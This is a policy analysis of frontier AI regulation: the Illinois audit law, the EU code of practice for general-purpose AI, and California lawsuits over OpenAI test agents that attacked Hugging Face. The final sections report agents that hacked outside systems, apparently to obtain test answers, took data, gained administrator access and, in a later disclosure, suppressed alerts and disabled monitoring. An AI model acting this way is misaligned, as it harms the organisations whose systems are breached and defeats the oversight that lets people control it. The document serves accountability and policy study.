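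Most of the opposition to SB 315 concerned the audit. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) argued on behalf of NetChoice, a technology trade association, that there were no recognised auditors of frontier AI safety, no licensing scheme and no accepted method. She objected that the law required companies to follow "generally accepted" standards that nobody had written, with fines of up to $3 million if they failed. She asked legislators either to remove the audit or to commission a study and delay the audit until the necessary standards were in place.

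In her letter, she also criticized a ban on unreasonable risk and a definition of child safety risk. Both were in SB 3261 but not in the version of SB 315 that the Senate had passed five days earlier. This does not affect her main argument, which was correct about the state of the profession.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that companies and auditors had until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal duty would create demand for expertise and standards. It also argued that the audit was modest, since checking whether a company kept its promises requires much less agreement about safety science than judging whether a model is safe. This argument is convincing for a promise like the ten days of testing, which an auditor can check mainly with contracts and access records. It is weaker for a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards, because two competent auditors might reach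 opposite conclusions.

Bos predicted that companies would face fines for failing to do the impossible, but this seems unlikely. The Attorney General would have to persuade a court to penalise a company that had hired a qualified auditor and opened its records. The lack of audit standards may be a bigger problem for the public. A company could look for a lenient auditor, and auditors would have a reason to be lenient if they wanted to be hired again the next year. The ban on fees that depend on the findings doesn't remove that reason. Illinois has not assigned anyone to write audit standards or accredit auditors, whereas the audit bill pending in New York would require state accreditation from 2029. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggested that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

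Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network told Schweikert (2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*) that audits would be expensive for start-ups with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold excludes nearly all such companies for now. Kudon answered that this was "not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, but a company that earns that much can probably afford an auditor.

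### Why two developers backed the audit

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Meta, opposed the bill, as did Chamber of Progress. These trade associations had other members to consider. An association often has to protect whichever member has the most to lose from a rule, and required audits set a precedent for technology companies that don't train frontier models. Bos also noted that NetChoice's views were not necessarily those of its members, so the associations' opposition doesn't show what any particular developer wanted.

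The audit required relatively little of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both already published frameworks that they had to follow under California's law, and Anthropic's policy had a section on external review. An audit would apply the same check to competitors and leave each company in control of the promises the auditor checks. Anthropic's public reason was that "enforceable accountability matters more than ever" as models become more powerful, according to the Daily Herald.

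OpenAI explained its position more fully after Pritzker signed the bill, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane wrote that every state should adopt independent audits, published frameworks and incident reports. He argued that matching state laws could create a national standard while Congress had not set one. He also warned states against "policy creep" and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. An audit of a company's own framework fits that position because it gives a state some assurance without letting the state judge the model.

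Kudon also appealed to uniformity in opposing the audit, arguing that three states should follow one framework and that Illinois was departing from it. OpenAI's preference for consistency therefore cannot fully explain its support. The criticism of SB 3444 probably mattered too. OpenAI disowned the liability clause and endorsed SB 315 in the same week, which suggests that it wanted to repair its reputation, although the company has not said so.

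### What the companies' support changed

Representative Daniel Didech proposed a yearly outside audit of developers' compliance with their own protocols more than a year before OpenAI or Anthropic endorsed SB 315. He introduced the proposal in February 2025 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), and he later sponsored SB 315 in the House.

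Schweikert reports that amendments in the week of 18 May drew on requests from Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, the non-profit Secure AI and Senate Republicans. The amendments set qualifications for auditors, specified what the audit should include, protected confidential information and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Schweikert does not say who asked for which change. The qualifications addressed a complaint from the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Protecting confidential information would have suited any developer.

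Anthropic's public record does not support blaming it for everything that SB 315 lost. The company had publicly backed SB 3261, which included the release ban and the list of unclear promises, and gave no public sign of wanting them removed. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab thought legislators had settled for what was politically achievable.

The companies' support probably mattered most in the votes. Because two of the leading developers favoured the bill, opponents could not easily argue that the industry was unable to comply. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Curran became a co-sponsor. New York legislators had dropped a similar audit requirement from their bill amid industry opposition. But the two states differ in many other ways, and the Illinois votes were so lopsided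 that SB 315 might well have passed without either company's support.

OpenAI supported the bill despite losing the concession it had sought since August 2025. Illinois gives developers no credit for signing the European code. A federal rule can substitute for the state's only if it requires comparable outside audits and about equally strict incident reporting.

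## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, less than three months before California enacted SB 53. Signing is voluntary, but companies have to obey the law behind the code, the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security turns many of the promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 into detailed procedures. It also gives European officials grounds to challenge a company's decision that a model is safe enough to release, while SB 53 gives California officials no such grounds.

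### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments on frontier AI. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

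The table compares the promises, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), with the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| Subject | Seoul commitments | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, during training | Run light tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment before release |
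| Thresholds | Set and explain the levels at which risk becomes intolerable | Set measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable; if not, withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary |
| Responsibility | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Define four kinds of responsibility, and provide staff, money, information and computing power |
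| Outsiders | Explain how outsiders are involved, if at all | Describe how they influence decisions, and normally have independent evaluators test the model |
| Incidents | No specific promise to report them | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two to 15 days |
| Publication | Publish, unless this would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information | Give full documents to the AI Office, but publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce risk |

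All the Seoul promises in the table reappear in the code, most of them in a stricter form. Publication is the exception. In Seoul, companies promised to be open with the public unless they had a good reason not to be, whereas under the code they share information with officials by default and publish it only under certain conditions.

European governments gave the AI Act its final approval on the same day as the Seoul announcement, so the Act's basic duties did not come from Seoul. The Act tells companies to assess and reduce serious risks but does not describe frameworks or thresholds. The code's drafters took the method of using frameworks and thresholds from existing practice. The evaluation group METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that early company policies already set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient.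 Governments had also helped turn the method into a shared promise, so no single company can take the credit.

### How a voluntary code gets legal force

The strictest duties in the AI Act apply to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most capable models that could cause widespread harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

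The code explains how to carry out these duties. A company that signs and follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. However, following the code is "not conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the Act.

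A company that refuses to sign the code has the same duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that the company may receive more requests for information.

Under the AI Act, unlike under SB 53, a company could follow its own framework and still break the law if the framework was inadequate.

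### From identifying a risk to releasing a model

Before releasing a model, a signatory has to complete five steps:

1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to infrastructure or privacy, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.
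2. It analyses each risk by gathering information, testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must try to draw out abilities that the model might hide, and use techniques at least as good as those of likely attackers.
3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It does this by comparing the results with levels set in its framework, leaving a safety margin for errors.
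4. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds protections and starts again from the first step. It cannot go ahead with the model until the risk is acceptable.
5. It sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and says what would make that justification fail. The report includes at least five random samples from each relevant test.

Suppose a company decides that manipulation becomes unacceptable if a model can change the voting intentions of 20% of the people who talk to it for ten minutes. Its new model changes the intentions of 17%, but the company thinks a skilled user could add five percentage points. That makes 22%, which is over the limit, so the company trains the model to refuse political persuasion and repeats the assessment. The result is now 8%, or 13% with the same five points added, and the company can release the model if its other risks are acceptable.

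The company chose the 20% limit itself, but it has to convince the AI Office that a model just below that limit is safe enough. The Office can run its own tests and disagree.

The code also makes it harder than SB 53 does to abandon a promise shortly before a release. A signatory must use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or an early search finds nobody suitable. The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. A company can still revise its framework, but it must log what it changed and why, and the framework must remain at least "state of the art". The code defines that phrase as going beyond accepted best practice, so companies cannot meet the standard just by all doing the same thing.

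Even so, the code leaves companies to judge which risk levels, safety margins and protections are "appropriate", and a company will usually know more about its model than the officials who review these choices. A company can also delay its full report by up to 15 business days if it sends a shorter interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. In that case, officials may see most of the test results only after the public has started using the model.

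### Where the code went beyond company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding for a young industry, and they measure companies' written commitments, not their practices. But a framework that matched the best score on each criterion would have reached 54%, so every company could have promised much more by adopting commitments that others had already made.

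Plans for loss of control were especially thin. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described open research questions when they should have described protections. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not anyone is injured. Signatories must set measurable levels for this risk and show that their models' risk is acceptable.

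This is a much stronger duty than most companies had accepted, but the science needed to meet it may not exist yet. If nobody can measure the risk well, a company that takes the code literally might have to hold back a model indefinitely. More likely, companies will submit weak evidence and the AI Office will have to decide whether to accept it.

The code may have changed how companies handle the risk of manipulation. In April 2025, three months before the final code, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate risk in its Preparedness Framework. By signing the code, it agreed to assess manipulation again. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) dates to 22 September, about ten weeks after the code came out. Google may have planned the change anyway, but the timing suggests that the code influenced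 its commitment in this case.

The code also expects companies to separate the people who build models from those who monitor the risks. A company meets this part if, among other things, a senior executive monitors risk without also being in charge of research or products. According to Stelling and colleagues, only Anthropic's framework described a similar post in detail, and the median score for having one was zero.

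The code's drafters may have followed Anthropic's example, but they had many others to draw on. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of the code's rules on responsibility for risk, traces them to good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist for implementing them. The code has to be read together with guidance from the AI Office, so officials can make vague wording more precise after companies have signed.

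### Who wrote it and who had access

Nine outside experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the safety chapter. Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake each chaired a working group with two vice-chairs. In a statement published in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the nine described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

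Companies took part in the consultations and also met separately with the drafters. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists "provider workshops" among the channels for feedback on the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, complained in April 2025 that these workshops gave the largest developers privileged access, while civil society groups had much less chance to question the drafters.

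The drafters' independence only partly answers this complaint, because even independent people may be swayed if they hear more from one side. The drafters needed to question companies about technical matters in the workshops, since only the developers knew in detail how they tested their models. But that does not explain why companies should have had more opportunity to argue about which risks the code covered.

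The changing treatment of discrimination is one way to judge whether this access mattered. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The final text includes non-discrimination among many examples that companies must draw on when they look for risks beyond the four compulsory ones.

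This change brought the code closer to company frameworks, which concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks. It is consistent with companies having used their access to narrow the code, but it could also follow from the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under that definition, the risk must be specific to the most capable models, which may exclude discrimination because much simpler software can also discriminate. The drafts alone are not enough to determine which consideration decided the matter.

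Loss of control, by contrast, was in the first draft and stayed in the final one, although companies had few protections against it. If lobbying had determined the list of risks, this would have been an obvious one to remove. Comparisons between drafts need some caution, though. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that a passage might have stayed the same only because the drafters had not yet worked on it.

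### Which companies signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The total overstates support for the safety chapter, because many signatories are small firms with no model advanced enough for the chapter to cover.

Of the 16 companies that made safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, eight signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the other seven, including Meta, did not sign. Some of the seven may have had no model in Europe that the safety chapter covered, but Meta's decision was deliberate. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

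Meta had promised in Seoul not to deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds, but it then refused to sign the code, which contains a similar rule. These positions are consistent if Meta objected to letting officials judge its thresholds, or to the chapters on copyright and transparency. Meta may also have refused because it releases models for anyone to download, and a company cannot easily recall a model once others have copies. However, Mistral AI signed the code even though it releases models in the same way.

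xAI's choice looks more like a position on safety. It supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules overreach, and its owner, Elon Musk, had backed California's stricter bill in 2024. It still has to satisfy the AI Act's copyright and transparency rules by other means.

Among the other companies, signing is a weak indicator of how a company approaches safety. Anthropic and Cohere, which had the highest and lowest scores in the study by Stelling and colleagues, both signed the full code. OpenAI signed and soon afterwards asked California to accept its signature as compliance with state rules, so it had a reason to sign besides safety. Google signed while a trade association that represents it opposed SB 53 in its existing form. Since the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, signing may have been the easier option for any company that expected scrutiny from officials.

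### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

During that first year, the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for certain "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule.

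The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict access to a model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, far more than the largest fine in California.

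The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected companies to have signed the code or to be meeting the requirements of its three chapters in another way. Companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A request for information is an early stage of enforcement, and a company can receive one without having done anything wrong.

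The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in these rules. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, even if nobody is hurt, so the code seems to cover the attack, which California's law did not. But the AI Act generally exempts tests done before a model's release, which left the case in a legal grey area, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The attack also happened shortly before the Commission's powers began.

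Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported his criticism in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, was also dissatisfied with enforcement.

A shortage of staff may limit what the Office can do. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and about 40 by the autumn. Its staff must judge whether some of the world's largest companies have set suitable thresholds, tested their models properly and left a wide enough safety margin. If they cannot check this work in detail, they will rely largely on the companies' own reports, and the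 code will in practice be closer to California's law than its text suggests.

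## The lawsuits over OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. California's SB 53 did not cover the attack, but two lawsuits over it rely on older state laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, mainly under a computer crime law. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about how safely it tested its models, and he is using the company's own safety statements as evidence.

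### What happened in July

About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents were running on experimental models in a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the test's answers, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

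It later emerged that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software repository, in May, and had taken data from Australian government websites. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that Bonta's list of incidents includes one in which agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own most important systems. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Bonta alleges that some of those agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

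Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California appears to be the first state to sue over the attack.

### A law against blaming the AI

The attack prompted federal bills on who should pay for harm done by agents, but California already had a law on part of that question. Governor Newsom signed AB 316 in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. When someone sues a company or person who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed them, the defendant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

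Suppose a shop uses an agent to buy stock, and the agent breaks into a supplier's accounts to give the shop a discount. If the supplier sues, AB 316 prevents the shop from defending itself by saying that nobody told the agent to do this. But the supplier still has to prove a legal wrong, such as negligence. The shop can still argue that the agent did not cause the loss, that a reasonable person could not have foreseen the break-in, or that the agent's developer was more to blame.

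Developers may still be able to make much of the forbidden argument by disputing foreseeability. A developer cannot argue that the AI acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the AI to do what it did, using much the same evidence. This helps explain why Bonta insists that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable".

AB 316 may also matter less in these two cases than some early coverage suggested. It refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in either case. LASST can point only to its own costs, while Bonta is seeking penalties and court orders for the public. If a court reads the phrase narrowly, OpenAI might be able to use the autonomy argument, although it would still be a poor answer to the claim that the company misled people.

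AB 316 shows little sign of drawing on a company proposal. The closest proposal is Anthropic's 2024 idea of shared liability for poor safety protocols. AB 316 is much broader because it covers users as well as developers and is not limited to catastrophes, but it creates no liability of its own.

### The non-profit's computer crime claim

LASST mainly claims that OpenAI broke California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing such access. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using Hugging Face's data and introducing a "computer contaminant" into its systems. It brought these claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices and allows plaintiffs to challenge a practice for violating another statute.

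LASST's first obstacle is that it was not the victim of the attack. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association suing the insurer Aetna, but the court required the costs to be separate from those of the lawsuit. LASST may find it harder to separate these costs, since bringing lawsuits is part of its work.

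The second is the word "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's allegation that OpenAI's staff or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness means suspecting something and deliberately avoiding finding out whether it is true. LASST points out that OpenAI had turned off the filters that would normally block dangerous hacking and had given its agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

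These choices are good evidence that OpenAI took a risk but weaker evidence that it knew about this attack, because a company can know that a model is good at hacking without knowing that it is hacking someone. The earlier incidents could help LASST, depending on when OpenAI learned of them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of escapes in the weeks before July. Ignoring those signs would make LASST's claim of wilful blindness much stronger, while missing them would suggest carelessness.

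LASST also calls it unfair for OpenAI to make other organisations bear the consequences of its risky decisions. It contrasts OpenAI's conduct with a letter that OpenAI and other technology leaders had signed, urging organisations to treat cyber defence as an immediate priority. The unfairness claim may not require LASST to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack, but it gives the judge a less definite standard to apply.

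LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It is not seeking damages. The order would largely repeat existing law, but breaking it would put OpenAI in contempt of court. If OpenAI did not know about the July attack until Hugging Face told it, a similar attack might not breach the order, which covers only knowing access. LASST has also requested a ban on unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which could cover careless testing. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

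### The Attorney General's nuisance claim

Bonta sued under the Unfair Competition Law and California's public nuisance law. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not list SB 53. A public nuisance is an interference with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people, such as factory smoke drifting across a town. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on internet-connected computers, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from "AI companies' unsafe experiments".

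States have used nuisance law against other modern industries, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld much of a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021, reasoning that nuisance law did not extend to making and selling lawful products. Bonta's case is closer to the factory example than either of these, because his complaint is mainly about OpenAI's own activity and its effects on outsiders, not about a product it sold.

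OpenAI could respond that an attack on one company did not interfere with a right of the whole community. Bonta answers that there were many other incidents and that a future one could affect almost any computer system. A court may be reluctant to treat the risk of a future attack as an existing nuisance.

OpenAI could also argue that it has already fixed the problem by introducing more isolated test environments and additional monitoring. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta points to OpenAI's disclosure in the autumn that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure is fairly strong evidence that the danger continued after July, although it came from OpenAI's own checks.

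### When a safety statement is deceptive

Under the Unfair Competition Law, a business practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. Bonta need not prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer relied on what it said. He therefore needs to show what OpenAI told people about its testing and how this differed from what the company did. The table lists the main contrasts he draws.

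| What OpenAI told the public | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight | It overlooked signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from the victim |
| It used secure environments, strong enough to stop models from causing harm outside | It used a "flawed and exploitable" environment, and has lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing |
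| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate |
| It had disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents | It acknowledged more than 80 such incidents to investigators |

The attack alone does not prove that the earlier statements were false, because safeguards can exist as described and still fail. Courts also tend to excuse vague praise, such as "robust" or "industry-leading", because customers do not take it as a factual claim. "Constant oversight" is easier to check. If OpenAI's records show that for long periods neither a person nor a monitoring system was watching the agents, Bonta could probably persuade a court that the phrase was misleading.

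The difference between 27 and 80 incidents looks bad for OpenAI, but outsiders do not yet know what the undisclosed incidents were. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that the Guardian reported the figure without explaining what it covered. OpenAI might show that the undisclosed incidents were minor or still under investigation. Bonta accuses the company of withholding the details he would need to judge this. He says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

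OpenAI's statements can also hurt it when they are true. Bonta cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about cyberattacks by AI to show that the company knew of the danger. He also quotes current and former employees who saw "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control. Like most frontier developers, OpenAI had issued both warnings, which help prove that harm was foreseeable, and assurances, which help prove deception if the company did not live up to them.

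Some of OpenAI's promises to California were already binding. When Bonta's office cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, the two sides signed an agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If OpenAI broke that agreement, the state would have a more direct argument than deception, because it would not need to show what the public understood. But the committee's reviews might not catch a weakness in a test environment.

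### Remedies and OpenAI's reply

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, return any money it obtained improperly and give up profits from its violations. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants together would owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, they would owe $5 billion. Courts have some discretion in how they count. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted each deceptive communication as a separate violation. Even so, an order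 to change how OpenAI tests models could affect safety more than a fine.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. He added that since the attack, the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

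The company may also argue that the federal government should decide these questions. The plaintiff in a separate Hawaii case writes in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit because AI regulation was a "political question" for Congress and the president. This fits the company's long-standing preference for federal rules. The argument would be weak against a charge of deception, since judges have applied consumer protection law to many industries without waiting for Congress to regulate them.

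Both cases are at an early stage, with no reported ruling by late November. Bonta continued to make his case in public, writing in his weekly newsletter of 22 November that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

### The federal inquiry and related suits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a similar power over unfair and deceptive practices. It generally considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including policies that no statute required. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the agency accused it of violating an earlier settlement over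 its privacy promises. Safety frameworks are an obvious next place to apply this power, although it may be harder to show that consumers chose a chatbot because of its developer's promises about bioweapons or test environments.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

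The inquiry shows that a federal agency can examine safety promises without a new law on frontier AI, and that Anthropic faces scrutiny despite supporting stricter regulation. It is not a finding that either company did anything wrong.

Florida had used the same approach before the attack, when its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over harm from ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that the ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT to the public while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. In September, Uthmeier asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

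On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other groups brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists a lawyer from LASST among the groups' counsel. The groups allege that several of these companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control. They want to halt further development of the most advanced models and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

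### Whether this punishes companies that promise more

These cases give companies a reason to be careful about what they promise. Suppose three developers each leave agents running unmonitored overnight, and each developer's agents attack another company. The first developer had announced, "We monitor every test at all hours." The second had said it monitored tests "as appropriate", and the third had said nothing. An attorney general could bring a nuisance claim against all three, but only the first has clearly made a false statement. The second could argue that it had judged overnight monitoring unnecessary.

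However, the first developer would face a deception claim because its statement was untrue, not because it had promised too much. It could have avoided the claim by monitoring its tests at night or by announcing that it monitored them only during working hours. A company that keeps a strict promise would not be liable for deception over that promise, and it may also be better protected against a nuisance or negligence claim. Staying silent would not fully protect a developer, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive.

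This is less reassuring for promises about the future. A company may sincerely promise to isolate every dangerous model and then find that newer models can defeat its methods. SB 53's good-faith exception would not help, because it does not extend to the Unfair Competition Law. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to describe what it does today without guaranteeing the result. That would reassure the public less than a promise, but it might be more accurate.

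A more serious worry is that lawsuits will discourage companies from disclosing what went wrong after an accident. LASST's complaint quotes OpenAI's published account of the test, so OpenAI gave its opponent evidence by publishing it. California courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, which lets a company improve its safeguards without admitting fault, but that protection may not extend to a report on what went wrong. However, Bonta's main complaint about disclosure is that OpenAI revealed too little, and a company that published nothing would still have to answer a valid subpoena. A legal duty to report such incidents would reduce the problem, because a company could no longer gain an advantage by keeping quiet.

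### Whether common practice is a defence

Pusateri's remark about "every major AI lab" suggests that OpenAI may defend itself by pointing to its competitors. There is some evidence that OpenAI's methods were ordinary. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as METR have testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

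Common practice would help OpenAI most against the nuisance claim, because the court must decide whether the company acted reasonably. But it would not be decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios, even though few tug companies supplied them at the time. Bonta could similarly argue that frontier developers have been too slow to isolate their tests. OpenAI has tightened its containment rules since the attack, which suggests that better isolation was possible, but limits on using later repairs as evidence might make this hard to argue in court.

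The defence would help little against the other claims. If OpenAI told the public that it constantly supervised its tests but did not, it would not matter that other developers supervised theirs just as loosely. Unauthorised access to a computer is illegal even if other companies' agents do it too.

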